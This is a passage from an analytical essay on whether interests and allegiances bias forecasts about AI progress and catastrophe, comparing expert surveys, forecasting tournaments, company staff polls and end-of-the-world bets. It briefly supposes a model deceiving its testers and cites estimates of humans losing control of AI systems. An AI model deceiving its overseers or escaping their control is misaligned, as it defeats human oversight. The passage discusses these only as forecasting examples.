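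The AI Digest entrants had the clearest allegiance, and they erred in both directions. They thought AI was important and overestimated how much of the public would agree, forecasting 2% when the result was 0.6%. That could be wishful thinking, but the gap was small, and many probably just picked a small round number. They also underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half, which people determined to believe that AI was taking over the economy would be unlikely to do. They may still have had motivated beliefs about catastrophe, which none of the benchmark questions tested.

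One XPT result fits motivated belief better. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look more for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they are less likely to get embarrassing feedback. If so, the worried group's short-range forecasts were less extreme because only those would be graded in 2024.

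The same pattern could appear without any such effect. Two people can study the same benchmark scores and agree on next year's, yet disagree completely about whether a much more capable system would try to harm anyone. Forecasters can extrapolate from past benchmark scores but have no such data on extinction, so they would disagree more about it even if they were all honest. The results so far don't show which side is right, because participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw.

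## How unscored expert surveys compare

Some of the most widely quoted dates for human-level AI come from surveys that nobody scores against outcomes. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the last two surveys and compares them with the first. The respondents resemble some of the experts in the XPT and LEAP, so their answers are a rough guide to what experts say when nobody will score their forecasts.

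### Three surveys and their dates

In 2022 the researchers wrote to people who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) replied. In 2023 they added four more venues and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They offered each respondent $50 for about 16 minutes' work, whatever the answers, and promised to anonymise the results.

Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every occupation. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 50% chance by 2045. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

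| Combined forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The expected wait for a 50% chance fell from 38 years to 24 for tasks and from 142 years to 93 for occupations, just over a third in both cases. The wider range of venues doesn't explain this, because researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers. So experts can revise their forecasts substantially in fourteen months without anyone scoring them.

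The surveyed experts hadn't always been so responsive. Between 2016 and 2022, their forecast for when AI could do every task moved by only one year, and their forecast for when it could do every occupation moved later by 26 years. Of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys.

### Different wording, different decade

Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as the chance that machines could do every task within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

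Someone with a settled view would answer consistently whether asked for a date or a probability. If they expect a 50% chance in 17 years, they should give a slightly higher probability for 20 years. But in 2023, people who gave dates reached a 50% chance after 17 years, while people who gave probabilities reached it after 34. Grace and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in the earlier surveys.

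This gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift was still real, since both surveys mixed the two formats and the date moved by about 12 years among respondents who gave dates. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers' opinions changed than of the date they expect.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference, 69 years in 2023. This is odd, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every job made up of those tasks. People who answered about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Also, the researchers told only those who answered about tasks to assume that science would continue without a major disruption.

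The researchers also asked people how far their own area of AI had moved toward human level since they joined it. At that pace, reaching human level would take a median of 19 more years, which is close to the answer for tasks but far from the answer for occupations.

Wording mattered for AI risk too. One group gave a median 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Another group gave a 10% chance of the same outcome happening because humans couldn't control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined.

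### How firmly respondents believed their answers

Many respondents probably had no number in mind and worked one out during the survey. Only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence that few respondents treated AI's future as an ideological issue. The low share makes bias from allegiance less of a concern, but it also means most answers came from people who hadn't studied the question closely.

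A number that someone has just made up, like the partisans' guesses about unemployment, is unlikely to be a strongly motivated belief and may be easy to change. Scoring could therefore change many survey answers without reducing any entrenched bias. But the averages don't show how individuals differ, and the few people who had thought hard about the question may have given the same answer in either format.

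Motivated reporting is also possible. In the earlier model of the exaggerating forecaster, anyone who gains at all from a higher number should say 100% if nobody will score it. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% or 10%, so most respondents didn't do this. They had little to gain from exaggerating, because each answer was anonymous and one of hundreds.

Respondents may have been less impartial about their own jobs. They expected AI researchers to be harder to automate than surgeons, and when naming jobs likely to be among the last automated, they most often chose ones in computing and mathematics. AI researchers may want to believe this, but it could also be because people know the difficulties of their own work better than those of other people's. Still, among respondents who gave dates, the predicted date for automating AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier between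 2022 and 2023.

### Milestones without a judge

The 2023 respondents also estimated when 39 narrower tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do them in less than a year if it chose to. For 33 of the tasks, the combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance within ten years. Most of those ten years are still to come, so any task that AI has clearly achieved by now will tend to look like one that researchers expected too late, and it will take longer to see which tasks they expected too early.

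Tournament organisers have to decide whether an event has happened, but AI Impacts didn't need to do this for its surveys. It kept the 2016 tasks on its list whether or not AI could already do them. One task was to write readable Python code for a simple algorithm, which GPT-4 could do months before the 2023 survey. The combined forecast still put the date when AI would have a 50% chance of doing this in the future, because the fitted curves start from the date of the survey.

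Respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do each of two tasks by 2028: build a payment-processing website from scratch, and fine-tune a language model without further human help. AI agents can very probably do both now, but a sceptic could still dispute how secure the website's payments must be or how much the fine-tuning must improve the model.

### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize solution

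It is easier to tell when AI has solved a famous mathematical problem, and both surveyed researchers and scored forecasters had estimated when that would happen. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the Millennium Prize Problems, which the institute unveiled in 2000, as some of the most difficult challenges in mathematics at the time. Each carries a $1 million prize.

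In September 2026 OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up" (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets computers check mathematical arguments.

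In the 2023 survey, researchers had estimated when AI could solve a long-standing problem of this kind. VentureBeat reported their combined answer as 27 years, or about 2050. That was three years after they expected machines to be better than humans at every task. (The two answers don't strictly conflict, since a machine could be better than every mathematician and still not solve the problem.)

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked 277 experts a similar question between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving 10% or less and another quarter giving 50% or more.

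Metaculus users also gave a 38% probability, as of November 2025, to *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). A later question (Metaculus, 2024) required the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast for that question in June 2026 was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered.

| Forecasters | When | Event | Forecast |
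|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed AI researchers | October 2023 | AI can solve a long-standing problem without further human input | 50% by about 2050 |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or helps substantially | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus users, isinlor's question | November 2025 | AI solves the next Millennium problem | 38% |
| Metaculus users, later question | June 2026 | AI solves one independently, with journal publication | 50% by December 2035 |

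Whether the Riemann proof resolves a forecast depends on the forecast's wording. The proof easily meets LEAP's description, which requires substantial help from AI. It fits the survey's description poorly because Alpöge guided the search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof also doesn't yet satisfy the question that requires journal publication, because Alpöge released code rather than a traditional paper.

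The survey's milestone didn't have to be a Millennium problem, though. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October 2026, and AI has very likely solved some long-standing problem without human help by now.

Different people judged the two proofs. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the Riemann proof the day after the announcement, according to MoveTheNeedle.news, and mathematicians had run it through several independent checking programs. The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof was about whether it solved the right problem. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole. So people could still argue about what counted as a solution, even though mathematicians had defined the problem carefully and $1 million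 was at stake.

### How far off each group was

If we treat September 2026 as the date AI reached the milestone, the surveyed researchers expected to wait 27 years but waited about three. LEAP's experts didn't give a date for a 50% chance, but a straight line between their two medians puts it around 2038. By that estimate, they expected to wait about 13 years but waited one.

LEAP's forecast missed by fewer years than the survey's, but its experts answered almost two years later, when models were much better at mathematics. Their question was also easier to satisfy because it counted substantial help. Relative to the actual wait, LEAP's error was even larger than the survey's. The median expert's forecast for 2030 has a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would get.

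Scored forecasters also had trouble after the first surprise. Williams reports that LEAP's superforecasters gave a 10% chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026, and that prediction markets gave low odds of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Scoring didn't sharply improve forecasts of AI in this case, though one miss doesn't prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated.

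All these forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, which also counts against the idea that AI experts exaggerate progress because they benefit from excitement about it. Researchers might have had a motive to underestimate it, for example if they liked to think of mathematics as especially human. We can't tell from the forecasts alone whether they had such a motive, and many of the same researchers might have been too optimistic about a product launch.

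### Other reasons the answers could differ

The Millennium Prize forecasts don't show that scored forecasts are better than unscored ones. Even a large difference would have been hard to attribute to scoring, because the 2023 survey and LEAP's first three rounds differed in many other ways.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | LEAP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2,778 authors of AI papers | 339 people from computer science, industry, economics and policy |
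| Median time | About 16 minutes | 44 minutes per survey |
| Payment | $50 | About $167 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy and for good explanations |
| Questions | Short descriptions of milestones | Detailed resolution rules and background data |
| Horizon | Usually up to 50 years | From the end of 2025 to 2040 |
| Main result | Average of fitted curves | Usually the median answer |

The XPT differed even more, because its participants spent months discussing their forecasts in teams. An expert who takes 44 minutes and reads background data may give a better answer than one who takes 16, even if nobody scores either answer. Prizes may partly explain why LEAP's experts take longer, but the experts also agreed to a monthly commitment and had to explain their reasoning in writing.

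A survey's result can depend on who takes part, even if no one's views change. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Overall, 31% of those invited replied, compared with 65% in the group from conferences on human-level AI. That group's median date for a 50% chance of such machines was 2040, while the other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. Because the conference group was the largest, the overall median was also 2040.

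Company employees were underrepresented in both of the newer samples. In the AI Impacts survey, the share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among those who didn't reply. In LEAP, staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of the original invitation list but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the lab staff who replied and adjusted for several other characteristics, which didn't change the results much. But these adjustments can't correct for lab employees who declined because their views differed from those of colleagues who took part.

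The choice of average can affect a survey's result more than who answers or whether their forecasts are scored. The median date in Müller and Bostrom's survey was 2040, but the mean of the same answers was 2081, because a few people gave dates centuries away. Grace and colleagues reduced the effect of such extreme answers by averaging probabilities instead of dates, but their figures still aren't directly comparable with LEAP's medians.

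The two groups gave surprisingly similar estimates of extinction risk, a question on which neither could be scored. The XPT's AI experts gave a median of 3% by 2100, and AI Impacts' respondents gave 5% within a century. The XPT figure came from a small group, with a margin of error from about 0.5% to 10%, and the AI Impacts figure also included outcomes in which humans survive but permanently lose power.

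### A randomised comparison

To isolate the effect of scoring, researchers would have to ask similar AI experts the same questions at the same time and randomly choose which experts to score. Neither AI Impacts nor LEAP was designed to do this. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which proper scoring rules produced more accurate forecasts than questions without incentives, but that isn't direct evidence about AI experts with a stake in the answer. The inflation research described earlier shows that paid and unpaid questions about the future can produce different answers, though the stake there was party loyalty and not a career.

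AI Impacts tested the effect of paying people to respond, though not of paying them for accuracy, in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It first offered $50 to one random group of 1,003 researchers and nothing to another. The offer substantially increased the response rate, so AI Impacts extended it to everyone.

Survey organisers could test scoring in much the same way. After people had agreed to take part, the organisers could tell a random half that their answers about the next two years would be graded and that accurate ones would earn more money. Everyone would also answer the usual long-range questions. In 2023 the two question formats produced dates 17 years apart, which would be a useful yardstick. If the promise of a score moved the long-range dates by much less than that, organisers would have more to gain from improving the wording of their questions than from paying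 for accuracy.

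## Whether interests and allegiances show in AI forecasts

Existing forecasts can offer some evidence of motivated belief, even without a randomised comparison. If motivated belief distorts AI forecasts, people with a stake in the answer should forecast differently from equally knowledgeable people without one. They should also respond more readily to evidence that suits them than to evidence that doesn't, and their errors should favour their interests more often than chance would explain.

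Each of these patterns can also appear without motivated belief. An employee who would profit from fast progress may predict it because they have seen next year's model. Someone who ignores a disappointing test result may have good reason to think the test was flawed. Several forecasts can err in the same direction because of a single surprise, as when better language models raised scores on all the XPT's benchmarks.

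### Employees and outside experts

LEAP's organisers compared computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers on 68 forecasts of AI progress from its first three surveys. Comparing each of the six pairs of groups on every forecast gave 408 comparisons, of which 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. The organisers saw no discernible difference between the groups, which contradicts the stereotypes of sceptical economists and optimistic company staff.

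This is evidence against a large effect of working in industry, but it doesn't rule out an effect at the leading AI companies. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 had given probabilities 20 percentage points higher than the other 56, the industry average would have risen by only about five points. The policy researchers came from organisations with very different views on AI, so the effects of their allegiances could also have cancelled out.

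The heads of AI companies expected much faster progress than the panel. In January 2025 Amodei predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, while the organisers reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match, not how likely that scenario was. Someone who expected progress to fall between two scenarios could answer 23% while thinking that the rapid one had almost no chance of coming true in full. The institute corrected its report.

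The gap between the leaders and the panel remains on other questions, but it is weak evidence of motivated belief. Someone who is raising money may publicly predict something they don't believe, which would be motivated reporting instead. In Todd's comparison, the leaders were also only a little too optimistic.

### A Nobel-level discovery by 2030

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and the American public mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected that AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

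*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026) summarises the methods in Korean. The staff survey had 1,334 responses from all departments, and the public survey had 10,980 from an online panel, weighted to match the adult population. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Counting them as people who didn't expect a discovery would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. When the pollsters repeated the public survey in September, the 39% had risen to 44%, the largest change on any question.

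Inside information could explain much of the gap. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents were working about six hours for every hour an employee worked. Among Anthropic's staff, 59% said AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Three months after the survey, an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the proof makes the staff's forecast look much more reasonable than the public's.

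Self-selection probably contributes too. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity, so people who expect AI to stall have little reason to work there.

Motive could widen the gap further. Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion, according to Nolan, so any employee who owns shares has a financial reason to hope that AI will be enormously useful. Fast progress would also vindicate employees who joined because they feared it, so answers to this question can't show whether a motive is financial or ideological. A question about the chance of catastrophe would separate the two better, because shareholders would prefer a low answer, while the fear that led the founders to start the company implies a high one.

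Staff who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found a very similar link among US workers. The staff result counts against a flattering bias, because employees who wanted to feel good about their work would be tempted to deny that automating jobs causes unemployment.

The comparison also doesn't control for knowledge. LEAP's experts, most of whom don't work for AI companies, expected more progress than the public on 71% of forecasts. Anthropic's staff would therefore probably disagree with the public even if none of them owned shares. A better test of motive would compare the staff with people who know as much but have less to gain, such as academic computer scientists with access to the same unreleased models.

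### Extinction estimates after months of debate

Allegiance to a cause may influence forecasts of catastrophe more than money does. At the end of the XPT, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute had paid bonuses for persuasive arguments, but few participants changed their minds. The two groups remained far apart on extinction through AI, with experts at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%.

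About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement treat preventing extinction as a priority, and having friends who share a cause could make it harder to conclude that the danger is small. But people may also have gone to the meetups because they were already worried.

Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about nuclear war. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that the median estimate of the probability of extinction through nuclear war was 0.55% among experts on the subject and 0.074% among superforecasters. The experts' figure is 7.4 times as high, close to the ratio of 7.9 for AI. It is also more than five times the estimate by Toby Ord, a philosopher whose views are influential in effective altruism, so the experts weren't simply repeating the movement's numbers.

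Participants who saw more risk from AI also tended to see more risk from pandemics and nuclear weapons. AI experts who were only exaggerating the importance of their own field would have no reason to give high estimates for nuclear war. Either a general allegiance to the cause of preventing extinction or a sincere belief that civilisation is fragile could explain the pattern.

The tournament's format may have discouraged people from changing their minds. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn, which would mean the tournament itself created some of the loyalty. Another doubted that people could resolve such complex questions through written comments read days apart.

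Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The institute is testing whether this skill predicts who will be reliable over the long run. But people with common views can do well at it by assuming others agree with them, so the result is only weak evidence that worried participants reasoned worse.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that worried and less worried participants were about equally accurate on the resolved questions. If the worried participants had distorted everything they learned about AI, we would expect them to have done worse. This is limited reassurance, because only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and a motivated belief might affect only forecasts about the distant future.

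### Accuracy by timeline camp

AI Digest's contest produced a similar result for people who disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Entrants who expected machines to do every task better than human workers by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than other entrants did. If they did so because they hoped for or feared fast progress, their predictions should have been less accurate.

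Epoch AI found that this group had an average score of −0.014 on the benchmarks, compared with 0.059 for entrants who expected such machines later, where higher is better. The leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference was tiny and could easily be due to chance. But the contest had few real sceptics, as 90% of entrants expected these machines by 2040. The comparison was therefore mostly between people who expected enormous changes soon and people who expected them slightly later.

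People can also agree on benchmarks and still disagree about timelines. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who differ over how well benchmark scores measure progress towards human-level AI. Both can accept every published score without changing their timelines much, so their disagreement isn't a sign that either is ignoring evidence.

### Superforecasters and AI forecasters

Superforecasters have a clearer stake in whether AI will outperform them. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of superforecasters who made forecasts in 2024. In LEAP's fifth survey, published in February 2026, the institute asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' result. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

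Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts to governments and companies, objected to that description. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that many respondents who gave early dates also thought the milestone wouldn't mean much. Many of the questions are about weather, sports or financial data, where AI benefits from easy access to information. New AI systems also enter every two weeks, so one could eventually win by luck.

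The superforecasters gave the earliest dates, which goes against their apparent interest, since people who wanted to believe that AI couldn't replace them should have given the latest. The forecast had resolution rules, but nobody was going to grade their opinion of what the milestone meant. They could therefore give an early date to protect their accuracy and still protect their professional pride by calling the test unfair. Their criticisms of the test may also be correct.

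Even the 2028 forecast may prove too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend in AI accuracy and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms. But matching superforecasters is easier than beating them, so the 2028 forecast could still be right.

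In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment called the institute's claim "clickbait" because the institute had compared current AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment had raised the same problem in February, but had also cited the superforecasters' large lead on the prediction-platform questions as evidence that humans were ahead. We would expect a company to give a leaderboard more weight when it is favourable, whether from motivated belief or to defend its product.

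The objection itself is reasonable. The institute lists the old human forecasts among its caveats and planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026. The institute has a stake too, since a benchmark attracts more attention when AI reaches a milestone on it.

### The case against each side

The best evidence of motivated belief among people who warn about AI is their mistakes about society. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario for the next five years. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the scenario was right about chatbots, AI agents and the size of training runs. But Kokotajlo also expected a surge in AI propaganda, AI that changed people's political views, and an internet split into ideological blocs. AI Digest's entrants similarly overestimated public concern about technology. In the XPT, the most worried participants gave extreme forecasts only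 on questions that nobody would grade for decades.

Nardo, who identifies with this group of forecasters, thinks politics is just harder to predict than technology because there is no steady trend to extend. But difficulty alone should produce errors in both directions, and these errors all exaggerate AI's effect on society. A better defence is that the errors may share a cause. Someone who overestimates how persuasive AI will become will also expect too much propaganda and too many changed minds, so one honest mistake could explain most of the errors.

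Sceptics tend to err in the other direction. Superforecasters underestimated both the XPT's benchmark scores and the chance of a second Millennium proof in 2026. Much of their skill is knowing how rarely dramatic changes happen, and that skill would become less valuable if AI kept producing them. Strict regulation could harm the business of Mechanize's founders. Even the AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed expected AI research to be harder to automate than surgery.

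But the superforecasters' record doesn't fit a simple attachment to the status quo. They have since raised their ratings of AI's importance more than LEAP's experts have, and they were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture.

### How honest forecasters can stay apart

Two forecasters can keep disagreeing even if neither has a motive to believe what they do. Suppose one starts with a 1% chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and the other starts with 20%. Both then learn that a model has deceived its testers, and both judge this to be five times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies each forecaster's odds by five. The first's odds go from 1:99 to 5:99, or about 5%, and the second's go from 1:4 to 5:4, or about 56%. The gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to 51,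 even though they responded identically to the evidence.

The XPT's participants may have had even less reason to converge. If they had already heard most of the arguments, months of discussion gave them little new evidence. They should still have moved towards each other if each group thought the other was as reliable as itself, but both had reasons to trust their own approach. Superforecasters had their forecasting records, and experts had their knowledge of the subject.

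According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, the two sides mostly disagreed about whether to take an "inside" or "outside" view of AI. The outside view starts from how often comparable things have happened, and no technology has ever caused human extinction. The inside view starts from how AI works and what a system more capable than people could do.

Most of the evidence fits an honest disagreement about where to start. That explains why the camps were about equally accurate in the short run, and why people who worried about AI also worried about pandemics and nuclear war. But motive could have influenced the choice of starting point, for example if someone adopted the inside view because their friends had. Given Little's proof about prior beliefs, a single set of forecasts can't settle whether it did, but changes in people's forecasts are more informative.

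### Observations that would separate the explanations

Researchers could collect forecasts from the same people before they join a company, while they work there, and after they have left and sold their shares. The table shows what each explanation predicts for an optimistic employee if no other explanation applies.

| Explanation | Before joining | While employed | After leaving and selling shares |
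|---|---|---|---|
| Inside information | Similar to other outsiders | More optimistic, and more accurate than outsiders | Advantage fades as the information gets old |
| Self-selection | Already optimistic | Little change | Little change |
| Motive | Any level of optimism | More optimistic without becoming more accurate | Less optimistic |

Forecasts about a competitor's products would also help distinguish motivated belief from general optimism about AI. Employees have less inside information about those products and may benefit financially if the products do poorly. Employees who are optimistic about AI in general should expect competitors to make fast progress too, so motive would be a more likely explanation if they were too optimistic only about their own company.

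Researchers could ask people on both sides of the AI risk debate to write down in advance how particular results would change their estimates. An honest forecaster should make the promised changes whether or not the results are welcome, while a motivated one would find reasons not to make the unwelcome changes. Researchers would have to compare how each person responds to welcome and unwelcome results, because some people are slow to change their minds about anything.

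A suitable question for this test, still open in the XPT, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) exists. The median expert gave this a 9% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. If he does say so, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only about 1.09 times the probability that the experts did, because both groups thought it very likely.

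Either result would mainly be evidence of accuracy. For evidence of motive, researchers could ask people now how the result would change their estimates of extinction risk, then check in 2030 whether they had updated as they said they would. Some superforecasters might say that human-level AI by 2030 would make them much more worried, and some experts might say that its absence would reassure them.

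## Why questions about AI catastrophe rarely get scored

The question about Bostrom should have an answer in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute expects the next wave of XPT results. But some of the tournament's other questions will never be scorable, and others can only be resolved in one side's favor.

### Bets that only the sceptic can collect

If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to settle bets or score forecasts. A pessimist who bets on extinction can therefore never collect if payment comes at the end. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem by having Caplan, the sceptic, pay first. Caplan describes the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans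 are still living on the Earth's surface.

For Yudkowsky this is a 13-year loan that he has to repay only if humanity survives. Let p be the chance that it doesn't, and r the interest rate, after inflation, at which he could otherwise borrow. He breaks even when

200(1 − p) = 100(1 + r)¹³

If Yudkowsky could borrow at no interest, he should accept Caplan's bet only if he puts the risk of the world ending above 50%. At 2% interest the threshold falls to 35%, and at about 5.5% it reaches zero, because the bet is then as cheap as any other loan. Caplan therefore calls it primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. An observer who doesn't know Yudkowsky's other options can't infer his beliefs from his acceptance. Yudkowsky also said he accepted in order to exploit Caplan's perfect record in public bets to keep the world from ending.

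Caplan (2026) repeated the offer on much more demanding terms in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Greg Colbourn, who expects AI to cause a catastrophe soon, took $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Because the debt doubles in under four years, he pays at least 19% a year. If he could borrow elsewhere at 2%, he would need to put the risk of catastrophe by then at about 46% to break even.

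Caplan argues that people who expect doom should borrow heavily to enjoy their final years, and says he has never met one who claims to be doing so. This is weak evidence that they are insincere. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 10% would be alarmed, but would lose money on Caplan's terms and have a 90% chance of facing the debts. Even someone who puts it at 60% may not want more money for holidays, because they want to survive.

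Colbourn has bet larger sums, but not only for the money. In a discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€*, he says that the signalling value matters too, that a smaller bet would have less impact, and that he has offered to bet up to $250,000. A bet that someone makes partly to show how serious they are is a less useful measure of belief, because they benefit from appearing worried, and scoring is meant to outweigh that kind of benefit.

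Paying the pessimist first also doesn't help the pessimist's reputation. Even if the true risk by 2030 were 40%, the sceptic would win every such bet that people survived to settle.

Prediction markets have the same difficulty. The page for *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, on the play-money site Manifold, also listed two markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2030. The ordinary one stood at 7%, and the other, which cancels all trades in 2027, stood at 12%. Neither price is much evidence about the risk. Traders in the ordinary market can never collect on extinction, so they can profit from "yes" only by selling to someone else at a higher price. Traders in the other market get their stakes back whatever they believed, so they lose little by leaving a silly price alone.

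People who expect AI to transform the world can make a fairer bet if they choose an outcome that would still let either side collect. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records one such bet, on whether US output per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side breaks even at a probability of 20%. But the bet is about how fast the economy grows, not how dangerous AI is, so someone who expects a catastrophe before any boom shows up in the statistics would gain nothing by joining MacAskill.

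### Decades without feedback

A researcher who is 30 today would be about 104 when questions about 2100 resolve. No one can learn from feedback that comes so late, and if forecasters think it unlikely that anyone will grade them, even a small benefit from exaggerating can outweigh the score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Organisers can settle short-run questions clearly, but people dispute how much those questions reveal about existential risk. The most relevant questions may take decades to resolve, and by then it could be too late to act.

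Good short-term questions are hard to find. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, sceptics and people worried about AI looked for questions whose answers would bring their views closer together. The two groups' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart, and the institute expected one of the best short-term questions to close that gap by about one point.

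The same people also made forecasts for the next thousand years, which nobody will score. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, and the worried group gave 40%. Severe harm included extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about when harm will occur, though the thousand-year question also covers more kinds of harm.

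Questions about catastrophe within a single year can be scored sooner, but the results are nearly uninformative. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that humans would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems by the end of 2026. Her Brier score would be almost the same if she had said 0%. Even if the risk were 0.5% every year, there would be a 61% chance of a century passing without such a loss of control.

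### Questions that fail on their wording

Forecasters can also wait for an answer and then find that nobody agrees on what the question meant. The disagreement is usually over the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares several definitions that the tournament's organisers used. The table gives the superforecasters' median answers.

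| What has to happen | Superforecasters' forecast |
|---|---|
| One system passes a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, and three other tests | 50% by 2060 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
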